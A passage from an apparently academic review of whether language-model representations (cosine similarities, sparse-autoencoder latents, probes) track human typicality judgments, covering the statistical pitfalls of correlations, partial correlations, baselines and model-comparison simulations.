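If SAE latents correspond to properties that people recognise, "robin" and "bird" might share more latents than "penguin" and "bird" do. This overlap might then follow human typicality better than the cosine between the original vectors does. Bolik and colleagues tested this by measuring overlap as the Jaccard similarity between sets of active latents.

They used 35 SAEs for the eight models in the AMI table, with dictionaries ranging from about 16,000 to about 262,000 latents. The SAEs also differ in how they keep most latents inactive. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, while a JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The Gemma SAEs add Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, so that the dictionary keeps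 general latents as well as specific ones. These SAEs have three sparsity levels, with target averages of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active latents.

Within most categories, the correlation coefficients for SAE overlap fluctuate around zero. This broadly holds for all the models, layers and SAE types, not only for the 270-million-parameter Gemma model used for the main results. Cosine similarity also gives weak and unstable correlations. The crimes category stands out in the static embeddings, where its correlation is strongly negative in many models but strongly positive in Llama 3.1 8B.

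Bolik and colleagues show the coefficients only in figures, without significance tests. If every true correlation were zero, the coefficients would have a standard deviation of 0.18, given about 31 items per category. About two thirds of the 34 categories would fall between −0.18 and 0.18, and one or two would by chance lie beyond ±0.36, the uncorrected significance threshold.

A true correlation of 0.10 in every category would be hard to distinguish reliably from zero by eye, because the scatter would be as wide and about ten of the 34 coefficients would still be negative. The average over the categories could distinguish the two, because its standard error would be only about 0.03. If the true correlation were 0.5 in most categories, hardly any coefficients would be negative. The figures are therefore good evidence against a strong relationship and weak evidence against a small one. They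 are also compatible with the median of about 0.09 for decoders in the pooled data.

Rankings from SAE overlap correlate strongly and positively with those from the model's own cosine similarities at the same layer. They also mostly correlate positively with rankings from the static embeddings, except in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, where the coefficients again scatter around zero. Rankings from different layers tend to agree, particularly for the SAEs with more active latents.

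This agreement makes it unlikely that noise in the Jaccard similarities is the main reason they fail to predict human typicality judgments, because a score that was mostly noise could not correlate strongly with anything. The agreement is weaker evidence that the overlap measures meaning. Bolik and colleagues point out that some agreement is expected because the SAE takes the same vector as its input. Both scores also come from the same tokens, and anything that affects both, such as the number of tokens in a word, would make them agree.

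The result supports a claim about only one readout, the number of latents an item shares with its category name. This count does not recover human typicality to any useful degree, and it does not clearly improve on cosine similarity. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the sets follow the model's internal similarity structure more closely than they follow human judgments. This accurately describes the correlations, but Bolik and colleagues don't test whether the model uses that structure.

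### A control with known features

Before relying on sets of latents, Bolik and colleagues checked that such sets can give sensible results. They simulated a model in which they knew every feature. Each feature was a direction in a 50-dimensional space, almost at right angles to the others, and was active 20% of the time at a fixed strength. Each simulated vector was the sum of the active directions. They trained SAEs on 15 million of these vectors.

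The test compares inputs with feature A alone, feature B alone, and both together. If the SAE represents features independently, the latents active for A and B together should be those active for A plus those active for B. Suppose A activates latents 2 and 7, and B activates latent 11. The combined input should then activate 2, 7 and 11. If it activates only 2 and 11, the Jaccard similarity with the expected set is 2/3. Precision (the share of active latents that were expected) is still 1, but recall (the share of expected latents that are active) falls to 2/3.

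All three measures were typically between 0.8 and 1.0. When an SAE with a small dictionary scored lower, the main cause was low recall, because combining features switched off expected latents but seldom activated unexpected ones. In a larger simulation, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, SAEs did badly when they had far fewer latents than there were features. Agreement rose sharply once the numbers of latents and features were comparable, and in some cases before that. When Bolik and colleagues took the feature directions from a real Gemma SAE, wide SAEs also did well, although agreement dipped at intermediate dictionary sizes.

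The simulation shows that an SAE can turn a combination of features into a union of sets when the features are independent, nearly orthogonal and either fully on or off. The simulation contains no words, categories or degrees of typicality, so it can't show that Jaccard similarity would detect typicality if a language model represented it. Testing that would require building a known typicality order into the simulated vectors and checking whether Jaccard similarity recovers it.

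They also grouped 30,000 snippets of real text by shared latents and found many coherent groups, such as one about political conferences. This evidence is qualitative and relies on a different score, which matches each token of one snippet with the most similar token of the other and counts the latents each pair shares. Recognising that two texts share a topic is also closer to sorting items into categories than to ranking birds by typicality.

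### Adding an adjective

The second experiment by Bolik and colleagues applies the same idea of a union to a real model. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents correspond to properties, the phrase should keep the latents of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives, mostly for colour, size or condition, inside the frame "This is a …". They compared the active latents at the noun's own tokens, and computed the share lost:

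lost share = (latents active for the bare noun but not with the adjectives) / (latents active for the bare noun)

If "shovel" activates 50 latents and 30 of them remain active in "yellow shovel", the lost share is 40%. In the experiment, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives, although the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. It was also higher in later layers, where a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents. TopK SAEs can't keep all of the noun's latents when an adjective activates new ones, because the number of active latents is fixed. JumpReLU SAEs don't have this limit, but they also lost many of the noun's latents.

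Counting latents as on or off makes some of these losses look larger than they are, because a small change can remove a latent that was barely above its threshold from the set. In the main Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80% had fallen to near zero at the noun, and few had become strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, almost all such latents had become clearly negative.

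Bolik and colleagues considered two mechanisms, interference and absorption. Interference occurs because latent directions are not exactly at right angles, so adding one can reduce another's activation. The team imitated this by adding random combinations of latent directions to the noun's vector. In the Gemma models, this produced losses of a similar size in some early and middle layers but did not reproduce the increase with depth. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one, as a latent for yellow tools might replace one for tools. Matryoshka training should reduce absorption, but SAEs trained with it lost latents in much the same way as the others. Neither mechanism alone seems sufficient to explain the losses.

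Nobody rated how much each adjective changed the concept, so the human side of this comparison is an assumption. It is reasonable for a yellow shovel. It is harder to say what loss counts as large without comparing other changes, such as replacing "shovel" with "spade" or "robin". If "spade" kept fewer of shovel's latents than "yellow shovel" did, the sets of latents would still reflect meaning to some extent, even with a loss of 40%.

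The experiment also doesn't bear directly on the typicality scores, which compare a word such as "robin" with "bird" in otherwise identical short sentences, with no adjective that could remove latents. Bolik and colleagues suggest the loss of latents as a possible intuition for why SAE overlap correlates so poorly with human judgments. To explain the poor correlation, they would need to connect the two experiments, for example by showing that SAEs with smaller losses of latents also have higher typicality correlations.

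## What a low correlation does not rule out

Weak typicality correlations can suggest that language models lack the human notion of typicality. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The score captures what the model represents about typicality.
2. The human ratings measure typicality.
3. The score and the ratings correlate weakly.
4. Therefore, the model does not represent typicality as people do.

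The evidence for a low correlation is good, at least for decoders in the pooled data. But a poor similarity score or poor human ratings would lower ρ even for a model that represented typicality exactly as people do, so any conclusion about the model's representations depends on the quality of both.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model's vectors contain no information about typicality, or that they contain it but don't arrange items by it. Some of the evidence below counts against the first claim, which is stronger, but leaves the second open.

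### Dominant dimensions

Cosine similarity adds up one product for each dimension, or entry, of the two vectors, so a dimension with much larger values than the rest can determine the result. Suppose the first two dimensions describe an animal, and the third is large and reflects something irrelevant, such as the word's position in the text. Let "bird" be (1, 0, 10), "robin" (1, 0, 3) and "penguin" (0, 1, 10). On the first two dimensions alone, robin has a cosine of 1 with "bird" and penguin has a cosine of 0. With all three, penguin scores 0.990 and robin 0.975, so penguin appears to be the more typical bird.

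*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found "rogue dimensions" in four early language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

A dimension can contribute heavily to cosine similarity without lowering ρ. If it has the same large value for every word, it pushes all cosines towards 1, but the other dimensions still determine their order. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the dimensions that contributed most and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After they removed one dimension, the new cosines accounted for only 5% of the variance in the old ones in the second-to-last layer of BERT, compared with 99.8% in Word2Vec.

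Standardising the vectors, by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made every dimension vary by the same amount. This raised the average correlation with human ratings on four collections of word pairs in almost every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Before the correction, the last layers seemed to represent word meaning worse than the middle ones. Afterwards they did about as well or better, so the similarity formula had caused the low correlations. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the models' predictions.

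Extreme values in hidden states are a much larger problem in some newer models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while those in Llama 3 8B never exceed about 40. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance, a share that takes hundreds of directions to reach in models without them.

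*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracted this baseline before comparing models. The subtraction makes cosines easier to interpret, but it doesn't change their order, so it can't improve a rank correlation.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment. In the nine models where a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, the average ρ between cosines and labels was 0.32. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, removing the top directions lowered ρ by 0.014, because those directions carried useful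 information.

A gain of 0.1 would roughly double a typical decoder's typicality correlation, but the correlation would still be weak. Dominant dimensions also seem unlikely to explain the weak correlations in decoders' static embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension from the static embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and XLNet and could still predict 99.9% of the variance in cosine similarity.

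Dominant dimensions are a more plausible explanation for BERT-large, whose correlation with the 1973 ratings disappears between the static embeddings and the best-clustering layer. Cosine similarity still sorts items into categories fairly well at such layers, so no irrelevant dimension can be completely determining the scores. But birds differ less from one another than from furniture, so a moderately dominant dimension could hide the differences among birds. Recomputing the typicality correlations with standardised vectors would be an easy way to test this.

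### The category name

People who rate penguins compare them with their idea of a bird, whereas the typicality score compares "penguin" with the vector for the word "bird", which reflects how writers use that word. Writers have more reason to point out that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is one, so atypical birds could even score higher.

Researchers could base other comparisons on psychological theories. In prototype theory, a category is organised around its most typical members, so researchers could compare each bird with the average vector of all the birds. In exemplar theory, people compare an item with instances they remember, so researchers could average a bird's similarities to individual birds. Shani and colleagues mention both theories without choosing between them.

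With either method, the researcher has to leave out the item being scored, because its similarity to itself would raise its score. This matters most in small categories. The 1973 ratings cover 48 items in eight categories, so an item would typically make up a sixth of its own category's average.

People also had context that the model lacked. They knew the category when they gave their ratings, but a decoder computes each vector only from the text up to that point, so in "This is a chicken" the vector for "chicken" can't reflect that the question is about birds and not food. Averaging over tokens causes a related problem. If a decoder's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "pen" and "guin", the average includes a vector for "pen" that contains nothing about penguins. Using only the last token avoids this, but its vector may partly reflect the model's prediction of the next token.

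### A model's answers and its own vectors

If cosines captured everything a model represents about words, they should closely match the model's own judgments of those words. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this without human ratings. The study gave eight instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) two tasks with the same 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a noun and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it produced five related words for each noun, 126 times over. The study collected more than 17.5 million responses.

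Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if they draw similar responses, as "cat" and "dog" would if both often led to "pet" and "fur". Schiekiera and colleagues calculated Pearson's r between these similarities and the cosines between the nouns' hidden states across 500,000 pairs of nouns. The table shows the correlation for each context in which the models read the nouns, averaged over models and layers.

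| Context for the hidden state | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A question about the word's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for the forced-choice task | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for the free-association task | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The free-association correlations are weak by the usual labels, but they don't show that the models fail to represent their own associations, since the models produced those associations. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute much of the difference between tasks to sparse data. Free answers spread over so many words that two nouns rarely share enough of them for a reliable comparison, while the forced-choice task concentrates answers on a fixed set of candidates.

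Typicality ratings don't have this sparsity problem, because people rate every item directly. The forced-choice result is therefore more relevant, and even there cosine similarity accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. Noise in the choices probably explains some of the rest, but cosine similarity may also miss some of what determines a model's choices.

The averages also hide large differences between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, the forced-choice correlation is 0.08 with ordinary sentences and 0.44 with the task instructions. In Mistral 7B, the same change in context lowers it from 0.46 to 0.35. With ordinary sentences, phi-4's correlation ranges from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the layer. A researcher who tried one context and one layer could therefore report almost no relationship for a model that shows a moderate one in another context or layer. Shani and colleagues report that their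 results held across different sentence frames, but similar frames may share a weakness.

### Trained probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from another model's vectors. A linear probe for typicality gives each dimension of an item's vector x its own weight:

predicted rating = w · x + b

The researcher chooses w and b to make the predictions as close as possible to the human ratings. If typicality depends on a direction that accounts for only 1% of the variance, the cosine with "bird" will barely reflect it, but a probe can give that direction a large weight and the others a weight near zero.

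This flexibility is also the main risk. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so with only 31 birds, a linear probe can almost always reproduce the ratings perfectly, even if the ratings were assigned at random. Its fit to these birds is therefore no evidence of what the model represents. To provide that evidence, the probe has to predict ratings for items it did not see in training.

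Researchers usually penalize large weights, which reduces overfitting, and test the probe on separate data. Schiekiera and colleagues show how to keep the data separate when the observations are pairs. They trained a regression to predict hidden-state similarities from other measures, including the model's behaviour. They assigned 80% of the nouns to training and 20% to testing, then formed pairs only within each group. If they had split the pairs instead, the same noun could have appeared in both groups, and the regression could have scored well by learning which nouns generally have high cosines.

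A simpler method is to learn a single direction. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) did this for negation by averaging the differences in hidden states across 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were negated. They tested the direction on 100 pairs with different predicates. In Gemma 3 4B, adding it while the model translated from English made 98% of the positive sentences negative, and subtracting it made 88% of the negative ones positive. Random directions typically had no effect.

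A researcher could look for a typicality direction by subtracting the average vector of atypical items from that of typical items in some categories, then checking whether this direction ranks items by typicality in the other categories. If it did, overfitting would be an unlikely explanation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because each category might have its own direction. A bird might be typical because it is small and flies, and a piece of furniture because people use it at home every day. Learning a separate direction for each category would take far more than 31 rated items.

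Even a probe that succeeds on new items might have learned something simpler than typicality, such as how common a word is. To check, the researcher should train the same probe on word frequency alone and on vectors from an untrained network, and repeat the procedure with shuffled ratings. If the original probe clearly outperforms all of these controls, the vectors probably contain information about typicality that cosine similarity did not capture. This would not show that the model arranges items by typicality, because training on human ratings determined which dimensions the probe used.

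### The human ratings

Restricting the range of a variable usually lowers its correlations. Suppose people rate how bird-like the items on a mixed list of birds, bats, fish and furniture are, and the ratings correlate with cosines to "bird" at 0.6. Now keep only the birds. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation on the full list and u is the birds' standard deviation in ratings divided by that of the full list. If u is 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.22, although the model and the ratings are the same.

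This is a good reason not to compare a typicality correlation with one from a more varied list, but it doesn't justify "correcting" 0.22 back to 0.6, because the typicality claim is about differences among birds, and the relationship is weak over that range. The datasets also include some items at the edges of their categories. Shani and colleagues give "bat" as an atypical bird, "squash" as a less typical fruit and "bandaid" as a less typical item of clothing. Word2Vec's results show that a moderate correlation is possible within this range of ratings.

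The ratings are also around 50 years old. People's ideas of typical clothing have probably changed more since the 1970s than their ideas of typical fruit, and a robin is unlikely to be the standard bird in countries without robins. If a model was trained on recent text by writers all over the world, its typicality scores might differ from the original ratings but match the judgments of people today. Word2Vec again limits how much this can explain, since its vectors date from 2013. New ratings from several countries would test this directly. With the existing data, researchers could check whether correlations are lower for clothing than for birds and fruit.

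Averaging can create a standard that matches nobody. If half of the raters give tomato a 6 as a vegetable and half give it a 2, its average is 4, the same as for an item that everyone rates 4. A model that perfectly represented one group's view would then correlate imperfectly with the average. With two equally large groups whose ratings have the same spread and correlate with each other at w, that model's correlation with the average would be

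√((1 + w) / 2)

Even if the two groups' ratings were unrelated (w = 0), the correlation would be 0.71. It would fall to 0.10 only if w were −0.98, meaning that one group almost exactly reversed the other's ratings. So this kind of disagreement can't explain a correlation of 0.10, and neither can ordinary rater unreliability.

### Closer agreement on other tasks

Models agree much better with human judgments in some comparisons. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on 2,539 word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. The model's choice was the word with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor.

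At their best layers, several models, including one with only 450 million parameters, matched the majority's choice 82% of the time, the same as the average for individual people. Choosing the best layer probably inflates the models' figures only slightly, because the standard error with this many triplets is less than one percentage point. Instruction tuning raised the Qwen2.5 models from about 0.66 to 0.79, so whether a model seems human-like can depend on which version a researcher tests.

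However, 82% is below the maximum of 100%, which a model would reach by always predicting the majority's choice. The models and the people also seem to make different errors. A model can depart from the majority on any triplet, but an individual can do so only where people disagree. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat". Linhardt and colleagues suggest, from a small set of examples, that people sometimes choose by association where models choose by type.

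Many of the triplets are much easier than the typicality comparisons, whose results look far worse in the same units: the median decoder puts about 53% of pairs in the right order. In one triplet, the choice is whether "watermill" or "fingerlike" is closer to "waterwheel", and in another, whether "pear" or "merchandise" is closer to "fruit". A typicality comparison is like a triplet with "bird" as the anchor and "robin" and "penguin" as the choices, both clearly related to it. A model can do well on the easy triplets without reliably ranking birds by typicality.

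Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether the models captured how strongly people agreed. If 15 of 20 people choose one word and 5 the other, agreement is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. They calculated a model's preference as 1 minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger cosine distance from the anchor, so distances of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.5. Agreement and preference correlated at less than 0.4 in every model. Models that matched people's choices more often usually had higher correlations, but every model matched the choices better than it matched how strongly people agreed on them. Typicality ratings also measure degree, so their weak correlations fit this pattern.

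*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* compares 77 models with human judgments of 128 THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The study turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map of the objects and fitted it to a map based on people's choices. The best models' maps accounted for roughly half of the variance in the human one. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good fit, ahead of model size and the amount of training data.

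These maps were built from the models' answers, not their hidden states, so a model might give human-like answers even if the cosine between an item and its category name predicts typicality poorly. The objects include animals, food, furniture and vehicles, so much of the human map consists of differences between categories. Instruction tuning moved objects in the same category closer together and different categories further apart. This change could improve the overall fit without making the order of items within any category more human-like.

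Both studies show that models share much of human similarity structure, which counts against any general claim that their concepts are unlike ours. They do not establish whether models also share the finer order within categories, so neither contradicts the typicality findings. Researchers could test for that finer order by running the triplet task with a category name as the anchor and two members of the category as the choices.

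### When many readouts fail

Defenders of the negative conclusion can reply that no readout is perfect, but if many reasonable ones all fail, the simplest explanation is that models don't represent typicality as people do. This is a good argument if the readouts have different weaknesses.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% credence that a model represents typicality, and each readout would detect typicality half the time if the model represents it and never otherwise. If five readouts with independent weaknesses all fail, the researcher's credence should drop to 3%. If all five share the same weakness and so succeed or fail together, it should drop only to 33%.

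Shani et al. and Bolik et al. apparently compared each item with its category name in every model and layer they tested. If the name is a poor stand-in for the category, it could have distorted every result. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about this comparison than about typicality in general.

A more varied search would include readouts like these:

| Readout | Weakness it avoids | Weakness it may have |
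|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the category name, standardised vectors | Dominant dimensions | Can amplify dimensions that are mostly noise |
| Cosine with the average of the other members | Unusual uses of the category name | Depends on which members are in the list |
| Average similarity to the closest members | Categories with no single centre | Favours items with near-synonyms in the list |
| Probe tested on new categories | Typicality in low-variance directions | May learn word frequency |
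| The model's own typicality ratings | Reliance on a formula for similarity | Depends on the prompt and on following instructions |

The researcher should list the readouts before looking at the correlations and report the results for all of them, including the layers and prompts that failed. The researcher should also test each readout on simulated vectors with a known typicality order, because otherwise a low correlation might only mean that the readout doesn't work.

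Choosing the best readout requires data separate from the test data. Nguyen and colleagues used one set of sentences to compute their directions, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final results. With typicality data, a researcher could choose the best readout on 17 of the 34 categories and test it on the other 17. With about 31 items per category, an average ρ above 0.09 in the test categories would be significant. If the average were 0.03, the 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.12. The researcher could then conclude that the best of the listed readouts has at most a weak relationship with typicality in categories like these, a much stronger negative result than one low correlation.

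## What a positive correlation does not establish

Some typicality correlations are clearly positive. Word2Vec's are between 0.35 and 0.44, and a number of decoders have smaller ones that are still significant. These results can suggest that the models share the human notion of typicality. The argument would be:

1. The model's score correlates with human typicality ratings more strongly than chance can explain.
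2. The best explanation for this correlation is that the model encodes the human notion of typicality.
3. Therefore, the model probably encodes it.

A significance test addresses only chance, and many other things can produce a correlation. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is 50% likely to encode typicality, and expects a significant positive correlation 90% of the time if it does. If chance were the only other explanation and produced such a result 5% of the time, a significant correlation should raise the researcher's estimate to about 95%. But if common words tend to have both higher typicality ratings and higher similarity scores, models that don't encode typicality might produce a significant correlation 60% of the time. The same result should then raise the estimate only to 60%.

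### Causes that scores and ratings can share

Any property of a word that affects both its similarity score and its rating can make the two correlate. Word frequency could be one such property. People see the word "robin" more often than "cassowary", and they may rate familiar birds as more typical. Cosine also varies with frequency, but not always in the direction that would create a misleading positive correlation. In the regression described earlier, cosine fell as words became more frequent, which could hide a real relationship with typicality.

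Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so word frequency can also affect a score through the number of tokens. Extra tokens tend to lower the Jaccard similarity with "bird". If birds with rare names are also less typical, ρ could be positive even if none of the latents had anything to do with typicality.

Spelling can also affect similarity scores. If a tokenizer splits "blackbird" into "black" and "bird", the averaged static vector for "blackbird" includes the vector for "bird". If the vectors for "black" and "bird" have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between "blackbird" and "bird" is 0.71. "Ladybird" would get the same score under the same conditions, even though it is an insect. Many tokenizers weaken this effect by using a different token for "bird" inside a word than for "bird" on its own.

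Co-occurrence in text is harder to classify. Word2Vec learns its vectors by predicting which words appear near each other, so if writers use "bird" more often near "robin" than near "penguin", the cosines will reflect that. This is how information about typicality gets into the vectors, so it doesn't count against the claim that they contain it. But it does weaken the evidence for the stronger claim that the model has something like the human notion of typicality, because co-occurrence alone could explain the correlation. "Cage" also appears near "bird", and a score that simply followed co-occurrence would rate it as a fairly typical bird.

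### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two lists agree after allowing for a third. With m for the model's scores, h for the human ratings and f for word frequency,

ρ(mh·f) = (ρ_mh − ρ_mf ρ_hf) / √((1 − ρ_mf²)(1 − ρ_hf²))

The partial rank correlation controlling for frequency is the correlation between the parts of the model's ranks and the human ranks that a straight-line fit to the frequency ranks leaves unexplained. Suppose the model's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.20 and with frequency at 0.50, and the ratings correlate with frequency at 0.40. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.40 = 0, so the partial correlation is 0. Frequency alone could therefore produce the correlation of 0.20, even though that correlation would be highly significant with 1,049 items.

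If the model's scores correlated with frequency at only 0.30, the partial correlation would be 0.09. If the scores correlated with frequency at −0.50 and had no correlation with the ratings, the partial correlation would be 0.25. Controlling for frequency can therefore reveal a relationship as well as remove one.

The result depends on how well the researcher measures frequency. Word counts differ between collections of text, and no count exactly matches what the raters had read and heard or what was in the model's training data. Suppose frequency explains the whole correlation of 0.20, as in the first example, but the counts correlate at only 0.80 with true frequency. The counts then correlate at 0.40 with the scores and 0.32 with the ratings, and the partial correlation is 0.08 instead of zero. With 1,049 items that would be statistically significant, so a researcher could report an effect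 "beyond frequency" when there is none.

Controlling for frequency can also remove too much. If people consider robins typical partly because they come across them often, familiarity is part of the human notion of typicality, and a model that had learned this part would lose credit for it. A partial correlation of zero gives no evidence of a link beyond frequency, but whether the model lacks the human notion depends on what that notion includes.

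A researcher could avoid much of this problem with a better list of words. "Chicken" and "turkey" are common words for atypical birds, while "wren" and "finch" are less common words for fairly typical ones. With enough words like these, frequency and typicality would be nearly unrelated across the list, and the researcher would need little statistical correction.

### Baselines

Another way to test an explanation is to compute a score from only the factors it mentions and see how well that score correlates with human judgments of the same items.

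| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Human ratings in shuffled order | Chance |
| Word frequency | Common words get higher ratings and higher scores |
| An untrained copy of the network | The tokenizer and the network's structure, without any learning |
| Static embeddings | Information about the word that is available before the layers process it |

Shuffled ratings are the weakest of these baselines, because shuffling destroys every relationship between scores and ratings, including those due to frequency. A researcher can make the test stricter by shuffling ratings only among items of similar frequency. The shuffled ratings then keep most of their relationship with frequency, so a correlation is significant only if it exceeds what frequency produces.

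An untrained network's similarity scores can correlate positively with human judgments because identical tokens get identical vectors, even when those vectors are random. If "blackbird" and "bird" share a token, their vectors will be similar before training. The number of tokens in a word also affects an untrained network's vectors.

A network trained on something other than human language is a stricter comparison. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) looked for correlations between models' hidden states and fMRI recordings of people doing language tasks, and found them only for models trained on human language. The correlations also depended on positional encoding, which gives a model information about word order. This is good evidence that a network's structure isn't enough to produce the correlations. But any model trained on human language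 also learns which words are common, so the comparison can't show whether the correlations reflect meaning or word frequency.

Static embeddings may already contain information about typicality. If a layer's ρ is no higher than that of the static embeddings, the model may still encode typicality, but there is no sign that its layers added to that information. In Shani and colleagues' results, the static embeddings have the higher correlation for most of the encoders.

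### Comparing two scores on the same items

Suppose a layer's cosines correlate with the ratings at 0.20 and static cosines at 0.15. Both correlations use the same items and ratings, so they should not be compared as if they came from separate samples. Some oddly rated birds in the sample would lower both correlations, which makes the difference between them more stable than either one.

A test that E. J. Williams published in 1959, and that James Steiger recommended in 1980, takes this into account. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two scores' correlations with the ratings, r₁₂ their correlation with each other, and r̄ the average of r₁ and r₂. Then

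t = (r₁ − r₂) √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2|R|(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³) )

|R| = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

with n − 3 degrees of freedom. The table applies it to correlations of 0.20 and 0.15 over 1,049 items.

| Correlation between the two scores | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 1.85 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 3.70 | 0.0002 |

Whether a difference of 0.05 is convincing thus depends on how strongly the two sets of scores correlate with each other, which papers seldom report. In a category of 31 items, the difference would not be significant even if the scores correlated at 0.9 (p = 0.55). The formula assumes Pearson correlations and normally distributed data, so it is only approximate for ranks. Researchers can instead resample the items several thousand times, compute both ρs in each resample, and check whether the 95% interval for their difference includes zero.

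A score can also add information to another score without being better than it. In the middle row of the table, the layer's score is not significantly better than the static one, but its partial correlation with the ratings, controlling for the static score, is 0.14, which is highly significant with 1,049 items.

When the human data are choices rather than ratings, a sign test can compare two models. It uses only the trials on which exactly one of the models correctly predicts the person's choice. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these trials. Avitan and Golan used this test on all 190 pairs of 20 vision models, with a Bonferroni correction. After they fitted each model to human judgments as flexibly as possible, several came close to the noise ceiling, and no single model was significantly better than all the others.

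### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Avitan and Golan then tested whether such a comparison could identify the right model when it was among the candidates. They used simulated data, for which they knew the right model, because nobody knows which model is right for real data.

They began with each model's vectors for the 1,854 images in the THINGS collection and fitted a linear transformation W that made the vectors predict people's odd-one-out choices. If X is the table of vectors, with one row per image, the fitted similarities are

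S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

For three images a, b and c, the probability that a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T))

The temperature, T, controls how random the choices are. Suppose robin and penguin have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with hammer. Hammer is then the odd one out with probability 0.79 if T is 1, and 0.58 if T is 2. Avitan and Golan fitted W to 4.5 million human judgments, then set T so that each model's simulated choices varied as much as people's.

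In each simulation, one of the 20 fitted models generated artificial choices for new sets of three images. The researchers then fitted the transformations of all 20 models, including the generating model, from scratch on part of this data and tested them on choices about images left out of the fitting. If the method works, the generating model should predict those choices best. The researchers ran 30 simulations with each model as the generator, for a total of 600 at each dataset size.

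With a few thousand training choices, the method identified the right model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000 choices, which is typical of smaller experiments, it was right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million choices, accuracy levelled off below 80%. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, accuracy levelled off near 70%.

The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often gave the best predictions for data that other models had generated. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own data. Differences in the number of adjustable weights don't seem to explain the errors, because limiting every model to 500 dimensions didn't improve the results. Models did worse at predicting their own data if the fitting had changed their similarities a lot, or if their fitted vectors varied along many dimensions.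 Even the generating model's type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text) was identified correctly only 73.7% of the time.

Restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but made predictions of human choices less accurate. Flexible fitting is useful because a model could represent objects much as people do but weight the objects' features differently. However, it can also make different models look alike.

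These results concern fitted linear transformations and come from vision models on one task. Neither Shani and colleagues nor Bolik and colleagues fitted anything to the typicality ratings. Avitan and Golan consider it unlikely that a model would reach high predictive accuracy by chance without such fitting. That is reasonable, but it gives little support to the positive inference from a weak correlation, because a weak correlation is far from high accuracy and may come from word frequency rather than chance.

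The results matter more for the typicality probes in the previous section. If probes trained on ten language models all predicted typicality in new categories, the model with the best probe would not necessarily have the concepts most like ours. Real comparisons also have a deeper problem, which Avitan and Golan acknowledge, because the candidates do not include the true model, the human mind.

### Similar geometry from different features

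Representational similarity analysis (RSA), introduced earlier, compares whole representational geometries, but it doesn't show why they match. A pattern of thousands of similarities seems harder to match by accident than a single list of scores, but shared causes could still produce the match. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a correlation of r = 0.55 between similarities from the vision network VGG-16 and human ones. The paper had to compare individual dimensions of the two representations to find out what the agreement consisted of.

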